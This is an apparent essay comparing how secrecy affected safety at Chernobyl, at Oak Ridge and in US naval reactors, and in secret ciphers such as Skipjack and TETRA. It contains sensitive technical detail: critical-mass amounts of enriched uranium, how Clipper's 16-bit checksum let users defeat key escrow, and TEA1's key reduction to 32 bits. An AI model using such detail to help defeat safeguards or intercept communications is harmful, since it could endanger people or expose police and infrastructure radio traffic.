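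In September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured at Chernobyl's Unit 1 and threw fuel into the surrounding graphite. The accident happened at the Energy Ministry's own plant, so the ministry did not depend on another ministry to learn about it. But Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government inquiry into the 1986 explosion, told the Politburo that the Energy Ministry had investigated the accident poorly and had established neither the causes nor who was responsible. The chief engineer lost his post and the director received a reprimand.

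The KGB, the Soviet security service, was also watching the plant. According to LB.ua (2026), a factory delivered defective pipes for the water circulation system in February 1976, and Bryukhanov passed them on for assembly when he should have sent them back. The KGB informed the regional committee in Kyiv. In LB.ua's judgement, the agency had no influence on conditions at the site, where people made unauthorised changes to design documents and workers stole whatever they could.

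These complaints concern bad construction rather than the physics of the reactor, and investigators found no damaged pipe that could have started the 1986 accident. They are also weak evidence that secrecy hid a danger from the plant, since the director already knew about the pipes and the regional officials had heard of them. A KGB report from after the explosion, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), describes rumours about the accident among foreign students in Kyiv and ends with instructions to informers to find out who was spreading panic.

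### How the operators came to take the blame

In August 1986, Legasov's delegation told foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna that an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the operators had caused the explosion. The IAEA's advisers had no other first-hand account and could not check the rules or the protection system against the reactor's design. They found the explanation plausible and did not try to develop alternatives. In their September 1986 report, INSAG-1, they repeated the charges but warned that a document written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

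Soviet specialists already knew more than this. The Kurchatov Institute had compared explanations in May and June, and the comparison pointed to the rods, according to Shteynberg's interview with NEI Magazine. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. Shcherbina told the Politburo about the positive scram effect on 3 July, but the delegation left it out.

Shteynberg doesn't know why, but he supposes that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to protect the reputation of the Soviet nuclear industry. He also says the Politburo emphasized the designers' errors, but the meeting notes show Shcherbina ranking the operators' mistakes first and the design second. The focus on the operators may therefore have been partly sincere, though an innocent reason for omitting the rods is harder to find.

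Shlyakhter and Wilson describe in *Chernobyl* how closely officials controlled the Soviet delegation at the Vienna meeting. Wilson, an American physicist, had talked his way in without a place in the US delegation. The Soviet delegates had orders to keep to the written report and not to meet foreigners or answer their questions, until Legasov insisted on more freedom. Legasov later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. Americans could read the report, but Soviet citizens could not, because officials classified it at home.

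Western analysts were apparently the first to raise the positive scram effect in public. Some could not reproduce the published power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987 but kept to the official account of the causes. In 1989 Shteynberg, a former chief engineer of Chernobyl who had joined the state regulator, persuaded its chairman to open a new investigation.

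NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give his commission the recorded data. The deputy chairman of the Supreme Court instead let the commission use evidence from the criminal case, which the court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. Many specialists inside the weapons ministry helped with calculations. In their 1992 report, INSAG-7, the IAEA's advisers revised most of the charges because of the commission's findings.

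| Charge against the operators in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed before the accident |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had the right to authorise this and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the signal might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
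| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, although the flow through some pumps was too high |
| They let the operating reactivity margin fall too low | True, but the operators did not know how this affected the void coefficient and the emergency rods |

The advisers still thought it reckless of the operators to change the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power, and they criticised the plant for running at half power for about eleven hours with the emergency cooling disconnected. But they now gave more weight to the design and to the system that had approved it. They wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the rods.

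### Secret, or merely not passed on

Shlyakhter and Wilson call the accident the inevitable result of secrecy. They argue that if people hide accidents, each plant can learn only from its own mistakes. They cite Dyatlov, who ran the test at Chernobyl and testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

The Leningrad case fits this argument well. Borets, an engineer with an obvious use for the information, tried to get it, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to give it to people from the Energy Ministry, where Borets worked. Even a strict need-to-know rule should have given the ministry's staff access, since they were about to run the same type of reactor. Under the same managers but without the secrecy, Borets would presumably have read the log and told his colleagues.

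Compartmentalization explains the later warnings less well. NIKIET sent its 1984 letter to every RBMK plant. Every operator could read the 15-rod limit in the operating instructions, though the instructions did not give the reason for it. There is no sign that anyone at the Energy Ministry asked for the 1976 recommendations or the 1980 study and was refused, but people who had learned not to ask would have left no record of it.

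Some lessons were lost for reasons other than secrecy. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the country's power units had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five years, 381 of them at RBMK plants and 104 at Chernobyl. He said ministries had discussed every event, but nobody had drawn general conclusions. In 1980 the government had ordered training centres for RBMK operators, but six years later there were none.

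Shlyakhter and Wilson use "secrecy" broadly, describing a whole society living in compartments with little communication between them. They also list bad design, missing safety analysis and the operators' own conduct among the causes, and accept that no single cause explains the accident. If every failure to communicate counts as secrecy, their claim is almost true by definition and does little to help anyone decide which rule to change.

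### Cost, production targets and weak regulation

Designers who know about a fault may still postpone fixing it. Shteynberg told NEI Magazine that economics always took priority when it conflicted with safety. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. Its factories could easily make the parts for an RBMK but could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that pressurised-water reactors required. Planners had compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but they eventually chose it because the equipment was easier to get.

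The same priorities affected the emergency shutdown system. In its design documents, NIKIET rejected the traditional rapid shutdown for most emergencies because an RBMK could supply a large share of its local grid, and preferred a controlled reduction in power that would keep the plant running. Shteynberg's commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the electricity supply rather than by whether it made the reactor safe. Shcherbina warned the Politburo that the new safety measures would worsen the plants' economic results.

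Operators felt this pressure through their pay. Bryukhanov earned a double salary for meeting the electricity quota, and other staff's pay also depended on output. Abakumov says the Leningrad crew broke the rules to save their bonuses. Yusov and colleagues blame the Leningrad accident mainly on the pressure for output and the operators' conduct, and treat the weapons ministry's secrecy as an indirect cause of the later Chernobyl accident.

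The Chernobyl operators knew about the 15-rod minimum, but on 25 April they ran the reactor for more than six hours with a calculated margin below it. They could have shut the reactor down, and they might have taken the limit more seriously if they had known what it was for. It is therefore difficult to tell how much they were influenced by ignorance and how much by pressure to keep producing power.

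The operators' violations made an accident more likely that night, but the commission also described how a crew might have reached the same situation without breaking any rule. In its example, a reactor is at full power with a margin of 26 rods when a problem on the grid makes the automatic system cut its thermal power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to less than 15 rods. The rules then required a shutdown, which could itself have caused an explosion.

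An independent regulator might have caught the problem, but until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of Medium Machine Building, the ministry responsible for the reactor. In 1975 that division and two other state bodies approved a safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 that did not list the ways the design broke the safety rules. A lack of independence, and probably of expertise, rather than secrecy, kept these inspectors from objecting.

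Secrecy may have worked less directly, by protecting the weapons ministry from critics who could have forced it to act. Kantrowitz would presumably call the design of the control rods a "cherished error" protected in this way. Shteynberg thinks that freedom from outside oversight, criticism and competition made the ministry arrogant. Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that the ministry had escaped scientific, state and party control.

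This is plausible, but the ministry had its own critics. They reached the right answer in 1976 and again in 1983 but could not make NIKIET follow it. The less secretive Energy Ministry did no better with its 1982 accident. In 1987 V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute also concluded that an accident like Chernobyl had been inevitable, but he blamed poor scientific management. He wrote that the scientists responsible had made too few studies of the core's physics and had ignored discrepancies between results from different methods. On this evidence, secrecy probably kept Chernobyl's operators from learning the lesson of Leningrad, but the faulty rods stayed in place mainly because their designers thought the danger remote and nobody could compel them to act.

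Secrecy did clearer harm to the public after the explosion. In the first weeks of May 1986, according to Shlyakhter and Wilson, private citizens in south-eastern Belarus appealed to children not to drink milk, but officials stopped the appeals because they might cause panic. Before the Vienna meeting, a delegate, Vladimir Demin, removed about six pages of the Soviet report that described contamination 100 kilometres north-east of the plant. He said Legasov had told him to, and Legasov said he had orders from above. Families in these areas could have changed what they ate if they had been warned.

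### The sharing of operating experience

The IAEA considered the lack of feedback from operating experience a critical factor in the Chernobyl accident. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States had led to far-reaching changes in training, procedures and the handling of accidents. The Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons, including the need to study operating experience systematically.

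Organisations that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Members report faults and near misses to one another, and teams of staff from other plants visit each site to review how it is run. The reviews are generally confidential, so operators can admit a mistake to others who run the same design without making it public.

Under such a system, Leningrad would have had to report its accident to everyone who ran an RBMK, and Borets would not have depended on the goodwill of a director from another ministry. The 1984 letter is a harder case, because the warning arrived and nobody used it. Visiting reviewers could have asked Chernobyl's managers what they had done about the letter, and the operators what the 15-rod limit was for. But WANO is an association of operators rather than a regulator, so it cannot make a designer replace a control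 rod.

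## Two secret American nuclear programmes: Oak Ridge and the Navy's reactors

The United States also built its first nuclear plants in secret, during the Second World War. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the army's compartmentalization kept the people handling uranium from learning of a lethal hazard until a visiting physicist noticed it. The US Navy has since operated more than 270 reactors of classified design and reports that none has had an accident.

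### How stored uranium can start a chain reaction

Oak Ridge was part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its plants separated uranium-235, which splits readily, from the much more common uranium-238. This produced enriched uranium, and gathering too much of it in one place is enough to start a chain reaction. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they split a nucleus. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. The reaction sustains itself once the lump reaches a size called the critical mass.

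The arrangement matters too. Eight equal cubes stacked into one large cube expose half as much surface as they do standing apart, so boxes that are harmless singly can be dangerous in a pile. Water is worse because it is a moderator, slowing neutrons as graphite does in an RBMK. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* describes two accidental chain reactions at Los Alamos in the 1950s that involved bare spheres of 53 and 54 kilograms of highly enriched uranium metal. In water, about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 can be enough to start one. A tank that goes critical releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone standing nearby, though it doesn't explode like a bomb.

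### The discovery at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, divided it into strict compartments. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalls that he could refer to uranium only by a code name, under threat of imprisonment. The fullest account of how this secrecy affected safety is *Los Alamos From Below*, by Richard Feynman, later a famous physicist but then a young group leader at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people below them had no idea what they were doing.

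Los Alamos needed to know how much uranium-235 was in Oak Ridge's samples, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, who headed a radioactivity group at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch. The army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. He saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of green uranium nitrate solution. They were still practising the chemistry, so he asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They saw no reason not to, and did not know that it might explode until he asked about it.

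The army had already considered this and concluded that there was no danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's recollection, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, but they didn't know how water affects neutrons. According to Feynman, the army first responded to Segrè's question by complaining that he had upset the staff.

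Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile one group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. When Feynman went to Oak Ridge with the results, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. The remedies were as simple as adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes farther apart.

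Oppenheimer had given Feynman a list of technically able people who had to attend his briefing. If they weren't there, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They came, but a lieutenant passed on the colonel's instruction to tell them only what to do, without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules unless they understood how the thing worked, and he repeated Oppenheimer's warning about responsibility. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed.

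Under the colonel's plan, Oak Ridge's staff would have known a limit but not the reason for it, much like Chernobyl's operators with their 15-rod minimum. Rules might have been enough for the rooms Feynman had seen, but engineers were about to design a new plant for the enriched material, and he could hardly write rules for pipes that nobody had drawn yet. Once the engineers knew the physics, they set up groups to make their own calculations and tried to design the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman came back a few months later to check the blueprints but couldn't read them, so he pointed at a symbol he hoped was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right, so they had presumably missed a valve that could cause a buildup.

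Feynman told these stories some thirty years later to entertain an audience, and he may have embellished them. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but the conversations are his recollection. His physics is fairly accurate. He says that water reduces the amount needed to less than a tenth, then corrects himself to a hundredth. The true minimum of 0.8 kilograms is a twenty-fifth of the army's figure of 20. His belief that the plant would otherwise have blown up is harder to accept. Oak Ridge had only tiny quantities of enriched uranium when Segrè visited, and somebody else might have noticed the problem before there was enough to be dangerous.

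Compartmentalization was clearly to blame for the ignorance. What Feynman taught at Oak Ridge was elementary at Los Alamos, and only the army's policy had kept it from the plant. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have raised the alarm, and the danger was discovered only because of an unrelated dispute about measurements. But the officers who had withheld the information wanted the plant to survive as much as Oppenheimer did, so they relented quickly once he raised the matter. The RBMK's designers did not yield so readily to critics at the Kurchatov Institute.

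After the war the secret sites shared what they knew with one another. In early 1946 an Oak Ridge team went to Los Alamos to test the kinds of accumulation that might form in its own plants. Ten years later *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff et al., 1956) pooled the knowledge of specialists from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the plutonium sites at Hanford and Rocky Flats.

### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

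Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole project with one another. When the first theorists arrived, Robert Serber explained everything his colleagues had worked out about the bomb. Junior scientists could contradict famous ones. Niels Bohr asked to discuss his ideas with Feynman before meeting the senior staff, because only Feynman would tell him when an idea was crazy. This openness also helped security. Feynman complained at general meetings that anyone could pull secret papers out through the bottom of the filing cabinets, and the laboratory eventually bought better ones.

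The army's enlisted technicians were at first outside this circle. The army had picked clever young men to run the laboratory's IBM calculating machines but told them nothing about the numbers they punched into cards. They solved three problems in nine months. Then Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain what the calculations were for. The group solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. They also found a quicker way to correct mistakes. An error on one card spread only to its neighbours in each cycle, so they ran a small deck of the ten or so cards around the error and merged it back into the full deck of fifty.

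The explanation was probably not the only reason the work sped up. The group's previous supervisor had become absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, so almost any new supervisor would have improved the pace. Still, the technicians are unlikely to have invented their shortcut without understanding the calculation.

Openness at Los Alamos also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and Groves's compartments were meant to guard against such spies. But the staff at Oak Ridge needed to know far less than Fuchs did, and the few facts about neutrons in Feynman's briefing would not have helped a spy much in building a bomb.

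Knowledge did not always prevent accidents either. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* records two at Los Alamos, in August 1945 and May 1946. In each, a physicist was placing material by hand around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it when a chain reaction started. The accidents killed both men, who understood the danger as well as anyone.

### The Navy's record

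The US Navy began developing reactors for ships in 1948 under Hyman Rickover, then a captain and later an admiral. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The programme, usually called Naval Reactors, belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy.

At the end of 2025 the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that Navy ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. A standard Navy text in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* gives slightly older totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years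 (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 handbook states that the program has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

The Navy's reactor safety record depends on what counts as an accident. Two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, sank with everyone aboard. The Navy does not count either as a reactor accident, and monitoring at the wrecks is meant to show whether the fuel has stayed intact. Many investigators think an emergency shutdown left the Thresher without power at depth, but that would not count as a reactor accident either.

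The definitions for radiation injuries are just as narrow. The programme's staff write in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) that no "abnormal occurrence" has ever injured a worker at its land-based facilities. They also describe a worker who in 1955 had a radioactive particle stuck in his ear canal for about nine days and lost 65 per cent of the hearing in that ear. His case presumably didn't qualify because an abnormal occurrence requires an external dose of at least 10 rem, twice the annual limit for workers.

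The Navy's reactors may have a far lower accident rate than civil ones, but even on the Navy's own definition, 7,700 reactor-years without an accident is too short a record to prove it. The world's civil power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down or exploded: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. At the same rate, the Navy would have expected 7,700 ÷ 4,000, or about 1.9 accidents, and the chance of none would have been e^−1.9, or about 15 per cent.

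### How the Navy runs its reactors

By law, Naval Reactors is responsible for its reactors from research and design to operation and disposal, and it selects and trains the people who run them. Its headquarters makes all major technical decisions and keeps representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. Rickover insisted on being able to point to the one person responsible when something went wrong. The Soviet weapons ministry, by contrast, designed a reactor that another ministry ran.

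Responsibility for safety was less clear at other American military reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors* (1966), a letter from expert advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, found the arrangements for naval reactors satisfactory. But the committee had trouble finding out who was responsible for the safety of the Army's and Air Force's reactors, five years after an accident at an Army reactor in Idaho had killed its three operators. The commission's regulatory staff did not routinely receive operating reports on all of these reactors, and it was unclear who should act on the reports that did arrive.

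Rickover also wanted operators to understand the reasons for what they did. The first crew of the Nautilus began studying at a reactor laboratory in 1952, more than two years before the submarine sailed. Recruits now spend 24 weeks in the classroom on subjects such as reactor physics and thermodynamics, then another 24 weeks learning to run a working reactor. They must qualify again on their own ship. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has trained more than 158,000 operators this way. Need-to-know rules still govern its classified papers, but the secrecy mainly keeps information from foreigners and the public, and operators get the kind of explanation that the colonel at Oak Ridge wanted to withhold.

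Staff must also report very small faults. Mueller and colleagues define a radiological "deficiency" as anything involving radiation that somebody could have done better. Reports of more serious ones, called "incidents", go to headquarters and the programme's director. As performance improved, the programme redefined smaller and smaller faults as incidents so that reports would keep coming. This is a sensible way to keep people alert, but it means nobody can use the number of incidents to tell whether safety is improving.

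At one site in Idaho, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1991), counted 199 radiological deficiencies in a single month, virtually all minor. Any departure from normal reactor operation produced a report that stayed open until the contractor had fixed the problem. The Navy's programme also learned from civil reactors. Between January 1988 and August 1990, one of its two laboratories checked 360 notices from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil plants, and found that 30 applied to its own reactors. Civil plants can learn less from the Navy because so much of its experience is classified.

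Naval Reactors is exempt from NRC regulation, but it has regularly asked outsiders with security clearances to review its designs. In one case GAO describes, the NRC feared that a land-based training reactor would release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors had the reactor modified. These reviews can be large. In *Navy Safety Report Review*, Grimes (1993) planned a review of the Navy's newest submarine design for the NRC. The plan involved 58 people, including managers, support staff and specialists in fields from metals to human factors. Twenty-six of them needed higher clearances. Grimes also asked for a lockable room with a safe, a secure telephone and two computers modified for classified work.

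Such access would have helped the invented gas plant's reviewer, who never learned how fast the vessels filled. But the NRC reviews naval reactors by invitation, and the Navy doesn't need a licence that the NRC could withdraw. The NRC can only advise the Navy, which has often taken its advice.

### What outsiders can check

GAO carried out the most thorough outside check. In 1989 a congressional subcommittee asked it to investigate allegations of overexposed workers, unsafe reactors and illegal dumping at the programme's laboratories. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 employees and contractors at one laboratory, offering to meet them at weekends or after work. They read thousands of classified documents, and a nuclear engineer examined the reactor designs. After reviewing more than 1,700 incident reports, they found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel and no basis for the claims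 of unsafe conditions.

However, GAO examined only the laboratories and the land-based training reactors, not ships. Its work was also more than thirty years old when Mueller and colleagues cited it in 2026 as their example of outside review.

GAO also asked whether Naval Reactors classified documents to hide embarrassing problems. It found some wrongly classified documents, but these were no more likely than others to describe problems. The auditors had not drawn a random sample, so this finding is only moderately reassuring. They thought the secrecy had fed public suspicion of the programme. A later review of the programme's secrecy rules, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, describes its first step as independent, although senior staff from the programme's own two laboratories carried it out.

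Outsiders can measure radioactivity in harbours without access to secret information. In 2025 the Navy tested 1,306 samples of harbour sediment for cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance to escape from its reactors' cooling systems, and detected none. Mueller and colleagues report that monitoring by state governments agrees with the Navy's, as did surveys by the federal Environmental Protection Agency, though the agency's latest surveys date from 2005. American nuclear-powered ships also visit more than 150 foreign ports, where a serious release would be hard to hide.

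The Navy has probably never had a major reactor accident. A melted core would have had many witnesses, and thousands of former sailors could talk about it, though at the risk of prosecution. Outsiders have much less reason to be confident about how many times the Navy has come close, because a near miss in mid-ocean would not leave the traces that a major accident would.

### Other explanations for the record

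The reactors themselves may explain much of the Navy's success. They are small, and the seven training reactors that GAO examined produced less power combined than one typical civil reactor. The Navy builds its fuel to survive the shock of battle. It also settled early on one basic reactor type. Its second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, used liquid metal as a coolant, but the Navy preferred pressurised water and has used it in every later ship, so engineers have had some seventy years to find the faults of a single type.

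Slow change cannot fully explain the Navy's safety record. Rickover's team put a reactor to sea less than seven years after founding the programme, without a reactor accident. The designs have also changed a good deal since then. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and modern ones last more than a million.

Having a single customer also helps. The Navy sets its own standards and pays for them, and unlike a power company, it doesn't lose money when a reactor is shut down. Its crews live beside the reactor, so everyone aboard has a strong interest in safety. But the Soviet navy was also a single customer that relied mainly on pressurised-water reactors and sent its crews to sea with them. A coolant leak on its submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of the K-431 in 1985 killed ten.

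The Soviet accidents suggest that the American navy's practices made its reactors safer, although its fuel and workmanship may also have been better. It is harder to say which practice mattered most, because Rickover introduced them together and ran the programme for more than 33 years.

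## Secret ciphers: the Clipper chip and TETRA police radio

A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read them. Its failure is harder to notice than a reactor meltdown, because an eavesdropper who has found a weakness can listen for years while the radios keep working. Users can't wait for accidents to show them whether a cipher is safe, so they depend on somebody having examined the design.

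### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

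Users can change a key that leaks, but a leaked design may mean replacing every device that contains it. Once a manufacturer has sold a million radios, somebody will eventually steal one or take one apart.

The principle does not require anyone to publish a design. Governments often keep the ciphers for their own classified messages secret as an extra obstacle, while trying to make them strong enough to stay secure if exposed. The case for publishing is instead that nobody can prove a practical cipher has no weakness. A designer's failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence, because he may miss the same flaw in testing that he missed in design. The failure of skilled outsiders is better evidence, provided they would have announced a success. In Crypto-Gram's *Declassifying Skipjack*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes how people in his field learn by breaking one another's designs.

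The most basic attack is to try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Against a good cipher, no other attack is much faster.

### The Clipper chip and its cleared reviewers

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, a published cipher with a 56-bit key. The US government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government announced it in April 1993.

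The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a new NSA cipher with an 80-bit key and a classified design. It also let police decrypt calls through a scheme called "key escrow". Two agencies each held half of a key unique to the chip. At the start of a call, the chip sent an "access field" containing the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police who had intercepted the call could identify the chip from this field, collect the two halves of its key and decrypt the conversation.

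Critics asked why anyone should trust an unpublished cipher from an agency that intercepts other people's messages. The government responded by inviting eleven outside experts to obtain clearances, study the design and report in public. Six declined, and the other five first met on 21 June 1993 and reported on 28 July.

In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by trying every key. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so there were 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret, which meant that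 Skipjack met Kerckhoffs's standard even though it was classified.

The panel gave two reasons for classifying the design, neither of which concerned the safety of the people making the calls. Anyone who knew the design could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but left out the police access. Publishing it would also reveal techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified messages.

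The panel had less evidence against a shortcut attack on Skipjack than its conclusion suggests. It admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years, and that it had mainly reviewed how the NSA designed and tested the cipher. According to the agency, dozens of its staff had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel ran some tests of its own, but on an NSA computer and with help from NSA programmers. One of the five reviewers was also working on AT&T's Clipper telephone. The reviewers may well have been right, but the public had to trust them, much as it would otherwise have had to trust the NSA.

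Their report was also limited to the cipher. NSA staff had briefed them on the access field, but they left the rest of the system for a later report, partly because engineers were still designing it.

### What Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, did not have access to the classified details. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that NSA staff visited the laboratory to answer questions and let him and a colleague publish their notes. The agency then invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a newer device with the same escrow system. To his surprise, it agreed to let him publish his results.

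Blaze wanted to know what forced a user to send a genuine access field. A receiving chip had to check the field before decrypting a call, but it could not read the locked part. It relied instead on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try made-up fields until one passed by chance, and then use Skipjack at full strength without giving the police access.

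The government replied in June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out, as Blaze had, that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. Finding a false field took about 28 minutes, too long to wait before a telephone call. The statement added that government researchers had known and accepted the risk that users could defeat the access feature.

If that is true, the designers had kept quiet about a limit on the one feature that justified the scheme. Police forces that expected to rely on the feature needed to know about the limit, as did citizens deciding whether the scheme was worth the loss of privacy. Classification helped to hide it from them, but Blaze still found it because he needed only a working device. He could have taken a chip out of an AT&T telephone, though the NSA's help made his work much easier.

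The NSA took the news with good humour. Some AT&T executives could not understand why their laboratory would publish the flaw, but Blaze's managers defended him. He does not think the flaw doomed Clipper. A growing store of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for thieves, and few customers would have paid for a special chip when software could encrypt almost for free.

### Skipjack after declassification

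The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) explains that companies would now be able to make products compatible with the government's. Schneier's less flattering account is that the NSA couldn't install tamper-resistant hardware fast enough for the military's new message system, which worked only with Skipjack and its companion algorithms. The NSA had to let people run the cipher as software, which anyone could take apart, so there was little point in keeping it secret.

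Outsiders started analysing Skipjack at once. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues wrote a first note after several hours of analysis, according to their paper *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). Skipjack scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds, and researchers usually attack a cipher with some rounds removed to see how much security margin it has. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 rounds, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is too slow to be practical, and it does not work on the full cipher.

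Open analysis therefore supported the panel, but it also showed that the design had little room for error. When the same researchers removed three of the cipher's 320 "exclusive-or" operations, a simple way of combining bits, they could break the altered version in seconds on a personal computer. Schneier had also thought that almost any small change to Skipjack would make it breakable.

Declassification also helped people who never used Skipjack. The attack on 31 rounds found patterns that the cipher can never produce and rejected any key that would produce them. The researchers used the same idea to improve the best known attacks on the ciphers IDEA and Khufu. Designers, who had already been checking for patterns that appeared too often, now knew to check for patterns that never appeared.

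Skipjack is good evidence that people working in secret can design a sound cipher. Kantrowitz had asked why America's secret service should be any better than others at finding its own mistakes. The NSA had an unusually good reason to look for mistakes in Skipjack, because it protected classified messages with ciphers from the same family.

### TETRA's shortened key

TETRA is a two-way radio standard that the European standards body ETSI adopted in 1995. Most of the world's police forces use it, according to *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023). Armies, railways, pipeline operators and electricity companies also use it, some of them to send commands to equipment.

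ETSI published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Approved manufacturers could see them after signing a nondisclosure agreement, and had to build their radios to resist reverse engineering. The restriction was contractual rather than a form of classification, but Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, says in Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that governments strongly recommended the secrecy.

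The secrecy around TETRA's ciphers lasted until 2023, when three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue published algorithms they had extracted from a Motorola radio. ETSI had approved one of these, TEA1, for general use around the world. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) showed that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. This cuts the number of possible keys from about a trillion trillion to 4.3 billion, and a single graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. Someone who finds the key can read the traffic and forge messages.

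The researchers call this a deliberate weakening. Murgatroyd objects to the word "backdoor" but does not deny that the weakening was intentional. He told Zetter that TEA1 had to satisfy export controls and that a cipher with a full 80 bits of strength could not have been exported.

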